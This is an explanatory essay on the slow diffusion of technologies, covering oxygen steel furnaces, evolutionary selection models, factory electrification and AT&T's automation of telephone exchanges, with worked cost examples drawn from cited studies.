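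According to Simcoe's *The Decline of the Integrated Steel Industry* (2016), a small Michigan company installed the first American oxygen furnace in 1954, but United States Steel built none until 1963 and Bethlehem Steel none until 1964. Oxygen furnaces made 17% of American steel in 1965 and 48% in 1970. In Japan, which adopted them in 1957, the shares in those years were 55% and 79%. American firms made their last open hearth steel in 1991, according to Steel Market Update (2019).

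Critics such as Walter Adams and Joel Dirlam argued in 1966 that the large American steel firms were backward. The Bent of Tau Beta Pi (2000), an engineering society's magazine, makes a similar charge and quotes a Bethlehem official who wanted a new facility to return 20% before tax even when it ran at only 60% to 70% of capacity. A firm that requires such a high return assigns a high capital cost to every new plant, so it keeps its old plants longer.

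The main reply is that these firms already had serviceable furnaces and little need for more. Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, cites estimates by Vaughan and Russell that an oxygen furnace cost $18 per ton of yearly capacity and saved at most $1.10 a ton in running costs compared with a new, efficient open hearth. When scrap was cheap, the oxygen furnace could cost over $7 a ton more to run, because open hearths could use more scrap. Over a twenty-year life, saving $1.10 a ton each year would earn a return of only 2% on the $18. A 10% return would have required a saving of $2.11 a ton, so even a firm that required a much lower return than Bethlehem did should have kept a modern open hearth.

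Engineers at the time made the same distinction between keeping old furnaces and building more of them. Pisher, in *The Competitive Open Hearth*, expected modernised open hearths to remain economic for many years but doubted that anyone would build new ones. Two employees of United States Steel also argued in 1967 that the oxygen furnace was attractive for new capacity but did not justify scrapping modern open hearths. Their employer had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the cost estimates support it.

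EBSCO's *Voest Develops the Basic Oxygen Process for Steelmaking* lists steelmakers' large investment in open hearths among the reasons they were reluctant to adopt the new process. Salter's rule justifies keeping the furnaces because of their low running costs, not because of the money already invested in them.

#### How much growth explains

Japan's steel industry grew much faster. *Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity* (Nakamura and Ohashi, 2005) reports that Japanese output grew by 15.2% a year from 1957 to 1968, or by a factor of about 4.7 over the period. If the six largest firms had grown at that rate and kept open hearth production constant, the open hearth share of their output would have fallen from 87% to about 18%. It fell to 7.5%, so they must also have cut open hearth production by more than half. Growth accounts for most of the change in shares, but Japanese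 firms also retired old furnaces.

However, Nakamura and Ohashi estimate that Japanese output would have grown by only 2.3% a year without the oxygen furnace. If so, much of the growth resulted from adopting the furnace and cannot also be an independent reason for its rapid spread. That would weaken the defence of the American firms, which might have grown faster with better furnaces. But a furnace that saved about a dollar a ton seems unlikely to have had so large an effect, unless it saved much more in Japan.

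They also credit Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which negotiated a single licence for all Japanese firms. The licence cost these firms about 0.36 cents per ton of steel, while North American firms faced royalties of 15 to 25 cents or more. This difference would have mattered to a firm close to breaking even, but the royalties were small next to a capital cost of around $2 a ton.

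The turnover formula gives a rough idea of how slow the Americans were. Bethlehem replaced 40-year-old open hearths in 1964, so N can be set at 40, with capacity assumed to grow by 2% a year and no early scrapping. The economists G. S. Maddala and Peter Knight did not consider the oxygen furnace commercially proven before 1959. Counting from that year, the formula gives it a share of 25% in 1965 and 42% in 1970, not far from the actual 17% and 48%. Counting from 1954, the share should already have been 42% in 1965. Whether the American record looks reasonable or poor therefore depends largely on when steelmakers should have trusted the new furnace.

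Tarr thinks steelmakers should have considered the basic oxygen furnace by 1956 and built no open hearths after that. By this standard, Bethlehem made a serious mistake in 1958, when it spent $200 million on a new open hearth shop at Sparrows Point in Maryland. Salter's rule can justify keeping an old furnace, but not building another when the alternative has a lower full cost. The Soviet Union made the same mistake on a larger scale. Its plan for 1959–65 assigned 79% of new steelmaking capacity to open hearths, although a United Nations steel committee with a Soviet member had advised against building more.

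Tarr nevertheless defends American managers with an index that divides the growth in oxygen furnace output by the growth in total steel output. The United States scored 132% for 1956–64 and 356% for 1964–74, the highest of 28 countries in both periods, compared with 61% and 100% for Japan. A score above 100% means firms were replacing old furnaces as well as expanding. But slow growth inflates the score. If all new capacity is oxygen furnaces, a country that expands by 2 million tons and replaces 5 million scores 350%, while one that expands by 50 million tons and replaces nothing scores 100%. Tarr acknowledges that the index favours countries that replace a lot of old capacity, so America's high score is weak evidence of good decisions.

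Other studies suggest that both sides were partly right. According to Maly, Meyer and Herregat's 1974 study of the furnace's spread found that economic conditions explained most of the differences between firms and between countries, while management style and motivation explained some. Tarr reports that their strongest positive finding was that expanding industries adopted faster. Oster (1982), in *The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms*, compared individual American plants and found that differences between firms depended on both the furnace's profitability at their plants and the size of the firm. If serviceable old plant were the whole explanation, firm size should have made no difference after allowing for profitability at each plant.

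### Skills tied to a technique

Workers' skills can also be specific to a vintage. A furnace crew learns over years how to control temperatures and when to schedule repairs, and much of that knowledge is useless on a different furnace. Nakamura and Ohashi estimate that Japanese plants lost more than 14% of their productivity when they switched from open hearths, because their experience with the old furnaces became obsolete. This loss is part of the cost of a new plant. If inexperience added $1 a unit to the running cost of the new plant in the first example, its full cost would rise from $9 to $10 until the workers had learned to use it.

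Chari and Hopenhayn (1991), in *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and the Diffusion of New Technology*, show why new workers may continue to learn an old technology when a newer one is available. In their model, each technology requires its own skills, and experienced workers make the novices beside them more productive. Novices can earn a good wage at once in an old technology because it has plenty of experienced workers. Those who join a new technology, where experienced workers are few, earn less at first but later have a scarce and valuable skill.

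Suppose that a worker trained on the old technique earns $40,000 a year in the first half of a career and $48,000 in the second, while a worker trained on the new technique earns $30,000 and then $63,000. If workers value a dollar in the second half at two thirds of a dollar in the first, the two careers are equally attractive, and some workers will choose each. Those who choose the old technique are investing in it even though they know a better one exists.

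In this model, use of a technology therefore peaks some time after it appears, then declines as newer ones replace it. Faster technical progress shifts workers towards more recent technologies, because old skills lose their value sooner. Skills can slow diffusion in this way, but they need not slow it much. In Japan the loss of productivity was large, yet Nakamura and Ohashi estimate that the oxygen furnace took only about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of output. Rapid growth may have helped, since new employees had no open hearth skills to lose.

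Investment in old machinery can continue for a similar reason. Owners can often improve part of a plant for much less than a new one would cost. Pisher describes how steelmakers used oxygen to speed up melting and refining in their open hearths. In the first example, suppose an improvement with a capital cost of $0.50 a unit cuts the old plant's running cost from $8 to $7. The improvement is worth making, and once the owner has paid for it, the full cost of a new plant has to fall below $7 before replacement pays. If that cost falls by 2% a year, the improvement keeps the old plant open for almost 13 years instead of six.

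### Techniques that need little new equipment

Capital costs hardly delay a technique that runs on equipment its users already own. If a new computer program reduces the cost of a task from $8 to $5 and costs $0.20 a task to install, its full cost is $5.20, and a firm should switch at once. The firm does not have to scrap its computers. The same is true of a better seed, a new way of organising a queue, and an AI system that already works under supervision and could run on the same computers without supervision.

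But software also spreads more slowly if it needs equipment that users don't have. A program that drives a lorry is useless to an owner whose lorry lacks cameras and electronic steering. The owner must either pay to fit them or wait until the lorry wears out, much as factory owners with serviceable steam engines had reason to put off buying electric motors. Firms can rent computing power instead of buying machines, but if demand grows quickly, someone still has to build the data centres and power supply.

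Old software can also stay in use for decades. A bank may have thousands of programs that depend on one another and a staff who know their faults. Each year, maintaining the programs costs less than replacing them all, so the bank trains another group of programmers to do it.

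## Evolutionary models: diffusion through the growth of better firms

A bank that keeps its old software may lose customers to one that started with a newer system. The newer system then handles a growing share of the country's accounts, even if no bank replaces its software. In evolutionary models, a technology can gain share both when firms that lack it switch to it and when firms that already have it grow faster than the rest.

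### Why firms keep their routines

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter set out this approach in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, a firm runs on routines, the settled ways in which its staff order materials, set prices and operate machines, rather than picking the best of all available techniques. Much of the knowledge in these routines is tacit, meaning that people can use it but could not write it all down. Dosi, in a chapter of Nakicenovic and Grübler's *Diffusion of Technologies and Social Behavior* (1991), adds that past experience limits where firms look for improvements, because they tend to search close to what they already do well.

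This causes delay in several ways. Managers mostly leave routines alone while profits are satisfactory, and search for something better when results disappoint. The search may take years to find anything. The firm then has to copy a practice it can see only from outside, and its first attempt may work badly. Porcile Meirelles (2012), in *Apresentação*, stresses that imitation takes effort, which often leads to small innovations by the imitator.

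Suppose a firm earns 16% on its capital, competition lowers that return by one point a year, and its managers will start searching if it drops below 10%. The search begins after six years and, with a 20% chance of success each year, takes five years on average. If the firm then needs three years to make its copy work properly, it gets the full benefit about 14 years after the practice became profitable, even if its managers heard of it in the first year. A firm with a local monopoly might never search, so high profits can delay adoption even though they make it easier to pay for.

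### Growth without switching

Now suppose that no firm ever switches. Firms with the better practice produce a share s of the industry's output and grow at a rate g₁, while the others grow at g₀. The industry as a whole grows at the weighted average, sg₁ + (1 − s)g₀. A group's share rises at the difference between its own growth rate and the average, so

ds/dt = s[g₁ − sg₁ − (1 − s)g₀] = g s(1 − s),

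where g = g₁ − g₀. This has the same form as the contagion equation, with the gap in growth rates in place of conversations between farmers. With a gap of 5 percentage points, the takeover time is ln 81 / 0.05, or 88 years. With a gap of 25 points it is about 18 years. A practice that starts with 1% of output also has to reach 10% first, which takes another 48 years in the slow case and almost 10 in the fast one.

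To see how large the gap is likely to be, suppose that all firms charge the same price and expand only by reinvesting profits. If the practice saves a fraction d of sales, firms reinvest a fraction f of their profits, and each dollar of yearly sales requires k dollars of capital, then

g = fd / k.

If firms reinvest half their profits and need 50 cents of capital per dollar of sales, a practice that saves 5% of sales lets the firms using it grow 5 percentage points faster than the others. To grow 25 points faster, they would need a practice that saves 25% of sales, unless they could also raise money from outside. Few practices save that much, so selection alone is usually slow.

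Copying speeds it up. Suppose that non-users switch at a yearly rate of cs, because a common practice is easier to find and copy than a rare one. If c is 0.10 and half the industry's output comes from users, then 5% of the remaining output switches each year. Adding the two routes gives

ds/dt = g s(1 − s) + cs(1 − s) = (g + c)s(1 − s).

The curve is still logistic, but its slope is now g + c.

| Copying rate c | Takeover time with a growth gap of 5 points | Takeover time with a growth gap of 25 points |
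|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 years | 17.6 years |
| 0.05 | 43.9 years | 14.6 years |
| 0.10 | 29.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 0.20 | 17.6 years | 9.8 years |

A gap of 5 points with a copying rate of 0.20 produces the same curve as a gap of 25 points with no copying, although firms that switched account for four fifths of the rise in the first industry and none of it in the second. According to Porcile Meirelles, selection is likely to dominate when knowledge is tacit, builds on earlier knowledge and is easy for its owner to protect. If followers can catch up quickly, more of the diffusion comes from learning.

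### The logistic law and the logistic curve

With more than two practices, the slope changes even if every growth rate stays the same. Metcalfe therefore distinguishes the logistic law from the logistic curve. The law applies to any number of competing techniques: the share of technique i changes at the rate

sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)(gᵢ − the average growth rate of the other techniques).

The share traces an ordinary logistic curve over time only in a special case, with two techniques whose use grows at constant rates.

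Suppose technique A starts with 90% of the market and does not grow, B has 9% and grows by 5% a year, and C has 1% and grows by 10%. B gains share at first because nearly all its competition comes from A, but C's expansion keeps raising the market's average growth rate. B's share peaks at 32% in year 45, when that average reaches 5%, and then declines, although B still grows at the same rate. C's growth advantage over the others starts at 9.5 percentage points and shrinks towards 5 as B replaces A as its main competitor. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to B's share over the first twenty years would miss the peak.

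Metcalfe uses the law to reinterpret Mansfield's study of twelve innovations. He reads Mansfield's two main factors, profitability and the size of the investment, as explaining why the use of one technique grows faster than that of its rivals, which makes Mansfield an evolutionary economist without knowing it. David similarly describes his own early work on thresholds as "rather vaguely Darwinian", because it involved competition between evolving techniques.

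The logistic law follows from the definition of a share, so no data could refute it. It holds whether use grows because firms with the technology expand or because other firms switch to it. Mansfield's count of users could rise only when a firm adopted, so his results are not evidence that better firms displaced worse ones. The law is useful because it directs attention to the growth rates, which still need an explanation.

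Between the wars, the American economists Simon Kuznets and Arthur Burns found that an industry's output tends to grow more slowly as the industry ages, which they attributed mainly to slowing technical progress. But in the evolutionary model, the growth of a winning technique's share slows even if technical progress does not. With a gap of 5 points, the share grows by almost 5% a year when it is near zero and by only 0.5% a year when it reaches 90%.

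### Firms that learn by using

*Innovation, Diversity and Diffusion* (Silverberg, Dosi and Orsenigo, 1988) combines selection, switching and learning in a computer simulation. Firms that are more competitive than the industry average gain market share, and those that are less competitive lose it. Each firm chooses between an established type of equipment and a new type with greater potential.

In Silverberg's later account in Nakicenovic and Grübler, the productivity of new equipment is its potential multiplied by the firm's skill in using it. A firm builds up skill through use, and some of what it learns spreads to other firms. A later adopter can therefore start from a public level of skill, which lags behind the average skill of existing users.

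For example, suppose the old equipment produces 100 units a day and the new equipment produces 150 when used with full skill. A pioneer that starts with 60% skill produces only 90 units a day, and its output stays below the old level until its skill reaches two thirds. If public skill has reached 70% by the time a second firm adopts, that firm starts at 105 units and avoids the loss.

Firms in the model buy equipment if it will repay its cost within a set period. Those that expect to benefit from starting early allow the new type a longer period, and Silverberg calls the extra time an anticipation bonus. The bonus differs between firms because none of them knows how fast skills will grow.

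The outcome depends on the speed of learning. If firms learn quickly from their own use and from each other, the pioneers gain the most market share. At intermediate speeds, a second mover can do better by letting the pioneers bear most of the cost of development. If learning is slow, diffusion reverses and the new equipment disappears, even though it could have been better. Faster learning of either kind shortens the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Pioneers keep their advantage even when their knowledge leaks to other firms faster, as long as they learn quickly enough themselves.

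The simulations produced nearly logistic diffusion curves for the industry, while the market shares of individual firms rose and fell in complicated patterns. Disagreement between firms was essential. An overoptimistic firm may ruin itself but leave behind enough public skill for others to succeed, while a firm that waits too long may lose so much of the market that it never catches up. Because the firms were invented, these results show what could happen, not how often it does.

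Other models give further reasons why a better technique may fail to gain share at first. Pérez and Ponce (2015) assume that adoption disrupts production and that the adopter recovers by using the technique. Rivals then have an incentive to undercut the adopter's prices, since it learns less if it sells less. In *Skill transferability and the stability of transition pathways*, a new technology can spread only if it is sufficiently superior when it arrives, because people usually know more about the established one. In a simulation of green technology, Hötte (2019) found that workers' ability to transfer their skills to the new machines had ambiguous effects on diffusion, possibly because workers whose skills transfer easily can also go back to the old machines easily.

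Population ecologists, who study how types of organisation multiply and die out, offer another explanation of the S-curve. In their models of density dependence, which Geroski includes in his survey, the spread of a technology depends on how many organisations already use it. The first users lack legitimacy, so banks hesitate to lend to them and customers are unsure about them. Each new user makes the technology seem more normal, so growth accelerates. Later, users compete for the same customers and staff, which slows growth. Legitimacy differs from information, because a lender may understand a new type of business well and still refuse to be the first to finance it. But both make adoption more likely as the number of users rises, so researchers cannot tell them apart just by counting users.

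### How much growth comes from reallocation

If selection matters, production should move from less productive firms to more productive ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, review evidence that jobs move between businesses on a large scale. In the United States, job creation and job destruction each exceed 10% of employment a year. About 90% of this reallocation is within narrowly defined industries. Differences in productivity between plants in an industry are large and persistent, and the least productive plants are the most likely to close.

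To measure the effect, economists divide an industry's productivity growth into parts. Suppose plants A and B each produce half the output, with productivity of 100 and 80, so the average is 90. Ten years later A has 60% of output and a productivity of 110, B has closed, and a new plant, C, has the other 40% and a productivity of 120. The average is now 114. The gain of 24 points breaks down as follows:

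| Source of the gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A became more productive | 0.5 × (110 − 100) | 5 |
| A, already above average, gained share | 0.1 × (100 − 90) | 1 |
| A gained share while improving | 0.1 × (110 − 100) | 1 |
| C entered above the old average | 0.4 × (120 − 90) | 12 |
| B, which was below average, closed | 0.5 × (90 − 80) | 5 |

Entry and exit account for 17 of the 24 points, and improvement within surviving plants accounts for only 5 or 6, depending on which category we put the third row in.

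Foster and colleagues attribute about 25% of productivity growth in American manufacturing to the entry and exit of plants, and the rest to improvements within surviving plants and shifts of production between them. In automobile repair, however, entry and exit accounted for virtually all the growth in output per worker. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* reports the same for American retailing in the 1990s, when productive new shops displaced much less productive ones. The productivity gap between new branches of national chains and the independent single shops that closed contributed disproportionately to this growth.

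Foster and colleagues found that these percentages vary with the business cycle, the industry and the method of calculation, and that entry and exit contribute more over longer periods, because selection and learning have more time to work. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2015) found that among factories in Chile and Korea, entry and exit accounted for a larger share of productivity growth when the economy was growing fast.

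The retail figures fit the evolutionary account well, but they do not measure the two routes directly. When a chain closes an old shop and opens a modern one across the road, the statistics record an exit and an entry, although the same firm has changed its methods. The figures also do not identify which practice made the new shops better. Foster and colleagues cite a manufacturing study which found that plants with advanced technologies tended to be more productive, but that adopting them was only weakly related to changes in productivity. Well-run plants may adopt new technology and also grow for other reasons.

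### Whether competition must eliminate a costly practice

The common argument that competition will eventually eliminate any practice that costs more than its alternative has four premises, any of which can fail: the difference in cost is real, firms turn higher profits into growth, lenders and regulators do not intervene, and losses arrive soon enough to matter.

An apparent saving may not be real. A factory that dismisses its quality inspectors might save 3% of sales immediately but later lose 4% through returned goods and departing customers. Even a real saving may not determine which firms grow, because selection acts on the whole firm. If a practice costs 2% of sales, but the firms that use it happen to have costs 6% lower elsewhere, they will grow faster and the practice will spread with them.

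Higher profits lead to growth only if owners want to expand and are able to. The owners of a profitable family firm may prefer to take the money out, and a talented manager may be unable to run ten plants as well as one. In the earlier example, a practice that saved 5% of sales had a takeover time of 88 years when firms reinvested half their profits. If they reinvest only a tenth, the gap in growth rates falls to 1 percentage point and the takeover time rises to 439 years.

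Lenders can slow selection by keeping a high-cost firm alive in the hope of recovering their money, and a rich owner can do the same by covering its losses. Lenders can also speed selection up by financing the expansion of better firms. Regulators may slow it by limiting price competition or the entry of new firms. They may also require every firm to follow the costly practice, so that no firm can gain an advantage by dropping it.

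Losses may also come too late or not at all. If firms with the costly practice grow by 1% a year while their rivals grow by 6%, their share shrinks, but their output still rises by 64% over fifty years. They may never make a loss, and managers who search only when results disappoint them would have little reason to change.

Selection can also favour a harmful practice when the harm is delayed. Suppose that banks which skip checks on borrowers grow 5 percentage points a year faster than careful banks until a recession ruins them twenty years later. If they start with 10% of all lending, selection alone raises their share to 23% before the recession. If careful banks also copy them at a rate of 0.10 a year, the share of lending without checks reaches 69%.

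## Reorganisation as a condition of payoff: electric factories and automatic telephone exchanges

Many new techniques save little without complementary investment, such as new buildings, a different order of work or new duties for staff. The models so far mostly assume that a firm can buy a technique and use it without such changes. Two changes are complements if each is worth more when the firm also makes the other. In extreme cases, making either change alone leaves the firm worse off than making neither.

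Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, a study of the American telephone company AT&T, set out a simple model of this problem. A firm has several activities, such as billing and customer service, and one shared task that enters into all of them. In a telephone company, the shared task is connecting calls. The running cost of activity i, per unit of output, is

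1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − βm.

Here γ₀ is 1 if machines do the shared task and 0 if people do it, and γᵢ is defined the same way for activity i. Automating both saves α. The firm also saves β if the two match, and m is 1 if they match (people do both or machines do both) and 0 otherwise. Billing, for example, costs less if its methods suit the way the company connects calls.

Suppose the firm has four activities, α is $0.20 and β is $0.15. Leaving out a further term for the complexity of large firms, its running costs are:

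| What the firm automates | Running cost per unit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.40 |
| One activity only | $3.45 |
| The shared task only | $3.60 |
| The shared task and one activity | $3.35 |
| The shared task and all four activities | $2.60 |

Any single change raises costs, so a manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only those that cut costs will never discover that changing everything would save 80 cents a unit.

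Automating all five tasks also requires a larger firm. If each task costs $1 million a year to automate, the firm must sell 6.25 million units a year to break even. If automating the shared task alone had saved the 80 cents, 1.25 million would have been enough. The need for complementary investment therefore raises the break-even threshold in the probit model.

### From line shafts to unit drive

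Until late in the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in most factories. The engine or wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, as Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to these line shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or even the entire factory.

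Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s, some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, let them stop one group while the others kept running, and typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% cut reduced total costs by less than 1%.

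Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It usually cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load. A motor driving a group could have less capacity than the individual motors combined, since the machines rarely all needed full power at once. Factories with unit drive often had five to seven times the total motor capacity that group drive would have required.

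The main benefits came from changes that the shafts had prevented. Managers could arrange machines in the order of production, so workers no longer carried materials back and forth between rows. Cranes could travel overhead in any part of the building. With no belts in the way, lighting improved, and there was less oil and greasy dust in the air. Machines ran at a steadier speed because they had no long belts to slip, and a firm could extend its plant without rehanging shafts. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that factories could now have a single storey and lighter walls, since the building no longer had to support the shafting.

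In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many had raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. If a product costs $1 to make, half of it for materials, making 20% more with the same workers and equipment cuts the other half from 50 cents to about 42, a saving of 8 cents. Group drive would save at most three quarters of a cent on coal.

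Crocker's reports came from enthusiasts, some of whom sold electrical equipment, so the typical gain was probably smaller. But even a 5% rise in output would have saved over 2 cents, about three times as much as the coal.

### Why factories took until the 1920s

Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. If the ceiling was 90%, the takeover time was about 28 years. But these figures include motors that only turned old line shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive, but Devine concludes from engineering debates, textbooks and the design of machinery that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War.

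One reason was that toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive, and one engineer called for a complete redesign of machine tools. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated their own current for 64% of their motor capacity, which many small firms could not afford. Power companies then built larger generating stations with steam turbines, and by 1919 they supplied 57% of motor capacity. Some also helped factories reorganise. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering work for free.

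David and Wright attribute slow adoption before the 1920s largely to serviceable plants that were not worth replacing. Owners could add motors to these plants more cheaply than they could change the layout, so many bought the new source of power without getting its main benefit. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new factories around unit drive.

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, made this history the best-known example of a long gap between a technique's first use and its payoff. He used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

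### The productivity surge and its other causes

The timing of productivity growth supports the argument. According to Devine, output per hour of work in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year after. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades, but rose by about half between 1919 and 1929.

The number of motors alone cannot explain this change. Their share of power capacity rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, and by 25 points in the next ten years. Yet total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by only 0.2% a year in the first decade and 5.3% in the second. This fits the view that the gains came from unit drive and new layouts, but it would also fit any other cause that began around 1920.

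David and Wright themselves emphasise one such cause, a change in the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year arrived from Europe in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut off the supply. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer. David and Wright argue that this change and electrification reinforced each other, partly because the risk of breakdowns in fast-moving factories made reliable workers more valuable.

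Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause but does not identify it, since wages, like electricity, affected every industry. Differences between industries are better evidence. Output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. But industries that built many new factories would have acquired more of other new machinery as well as more motors, so this correlation may overstate the effect of electricity.

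Productivity records from Britain and Japan broadly fit the argument. British manufacturing productivity grew by 0.6% a year from 1873 to 1913 and 1.9% from 1924 to 1937. Growth was faster after 1929, as Britain completed most of its national grid, than in the late 1920s. In Japan, the rate rose from 2.2% a year in 1908–20 to 4.3% in the 1920s and then fell back to 2.2%, although an older set of estimates shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years around them.

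The size of the British gain is harder to explain. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones, but their productivity growth never approached the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of adapting to high wages, and that high school graduates found it easier to learn a series of new routines. In this explanation, the workforce is another complementary investment. This is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test, because differences between workforces could explain either a large gain or a small one.

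Growth-accounting studies credit electrification with between a quarter and half of the growth in American manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929, according to *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025).

There is also reason to doubt how far the history applies to computers. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, warn that similar growth figures for electricity and computers may be a coincidence, and that nobody can predict the path of one from the curve of the other. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity was more widely adopted than computers, while the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

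### Individual factories in North Carolina

National totals can't show whether the factories that electrified were the ones that became more productive. The manuscript records of the American manufacturing census for this period no longer exist, so Damron used reports that North Carolina's labour department published between 1905 and 1926. He linked the entries for 714 cotton mills over time to compare changes in mills that electrified with changes in those that did not. In 1905, 5% of the state's textile mills used electricity and 82% used steam. By 1926, 83% used electricity and 17% used steam.

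Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity compared with other factories. They also used more capital and energy, but this explains relatively little of the rise in output per worker. Damron found no sign that they gained by running night shifts or making better products. Average wages rose, though the best-paid workers gained most and labour's share of output fell.

This supports the claim that electricity did more than cut the fuel bill. It is weaker evidence about reorganisation, because the reports record whether a factory used electricity but not whether it changed its layout or gave each machine a motor. An owner may also have electrified as part of a wider modernisation, and comparing the same mill at different dates cannot rule this out.

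Damron's results on which factories adopted are more informative about delay. Factories with steam engines were more likely to electrify than those with water power, which Damron attributes to the money owners had already sunk in water power. Under Salter's scrapping rule, this would matter because an old water wheel needs no fuel and so costs little to keep. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to adopt, but only within about 30 kilometres. Some owners were therefore waiting for transmission lines or finance, and reorganising the shop floor would not have helped them.

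### What depended on telephone operators

AT&T faced few of these obstacles. It could raise capital easily, made its own equipment and knew about automatic switching from early on. Yet it converted its last manual exchange almost ninety years after the automatic switch was invented.

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was a competitor's wife and was diverting his calls. AT&T first offered dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Automatic switching covered 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

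Operators were hard to replace because, as Feigenbaum and Gross explain, much of the business depended on them. They timed calls and wrote the tickets that clerks used to prepare bills. They helped callers who had the wrong number or did not know how to reach someone, and dealt with emergencies. Telephone sets, numbers and directories were designed for callers who would speak to a person. Operators' wages were the main cost that varied with the number of calls, so they affected the prices that regulators approved.

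Telephone numbers also had to change, because callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by a four-digit number, and a dial could not transmit a name. AT&T put letters beside the digits on the dial so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Without a system like this, dialling might not have been feasible in cities with many exchanges.

For each local conversion, the company then installed the new switches, sometimes in a new building, and distributed dial telephones and directories. It taught customers to dial through newspapers, short films and demonstrations. It had to find new ways to handle billing, information and emergency calls, and to hire temporary operators who would lose their jobs on the day of the change. Because cities changed over at different times, engineers designed equipment to connect automatic exchanges with manual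 ones.

The switch itself was also inadequate at first, so it is uncertain how much of the first thirty years of delay came from all this. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic equipment saved little money and gave no better service than operators, who were fast and accurate. After about another decade of development, automatic switches matched operators' speed and error rate. In 1917 the company began recommending them for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

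Some independent telephone companies adopted Strowger's system much earlier than AT&T, especially in small rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. The equipment was therefore good enough for some purposes while AT&T was still testing it. These companies may have had less to reorganise, or may have been willing to accept worse service.

### Evidence from local conversions

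Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers for the dates when cities converted to automatic telephone exchanges, and combined these dates with individual census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had converted by the 1940 census. They compare changes in telephone employment between cities that converted and cities that had not yet done so, allowing for trends that differ by state and city size.

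Conversion reduced the number of operators by nearly half and the industry's total local employment by about 30%. Long-distance, information and emergency calls still needed operators, and those who remained were older on average, perhaps because the remaining work was harder. The number of clerks and mechanics grew. There were fewer electricians but more electrical engineers, and more managers and quality inspectors, though from a low base.

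These results are good evidence that automating one task changed many other jobs, but not that the need for these changes delayed automation. The study would find the same changes in employment even if a company reorganised its staff quickly once it had a good switch. The evidence for delay therefore comes mainly from AT&T's internal records, which describe years of trials and redesign.

### Why small exchanges came last

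The need for redesign also cannot explain why automation took another 59 years after Norfolk. By then AT&T had a numbering system and a set of procedures it could repeat in each town. The Depression and the Second World War slowed conversion, but not for long enough to account for the delay. City size is a much better explanation:

| Rank of city by population in 1910 | Share with some automatic switching by 1940 |
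|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| Below 500 | 7% |

AT&T's managers had also complained of a shortage of operators. But cities where more young women already had jobs were no more likely to convert early, so tight local labour markets do not appear to explain the order in which cities converted.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that large exchanges gained far more from automation because they were so complex. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million, a city with 10,000 has about 50 million, and one with 45,000 has just over a billion. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, the saving from automation rises roughly with the square of the number of subscribers.

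Suppose that automation saves one cent a year for each possible connection and costs $50,000 a year. The city saves about $500,000 a year and the town only $5,000, and an exchange breaks even at about 3,160 subscribers. If better equipment doubles the saving per connection, the break-even size falls by only 29%, to about 2,240. The saving would have to grow a hundredfold relative to the cost of the equipment to cut the break-even size to a tenth. Steady technical progress would therefore take a long time to reach the smallest towns. This affected the national total because more than 40% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940.

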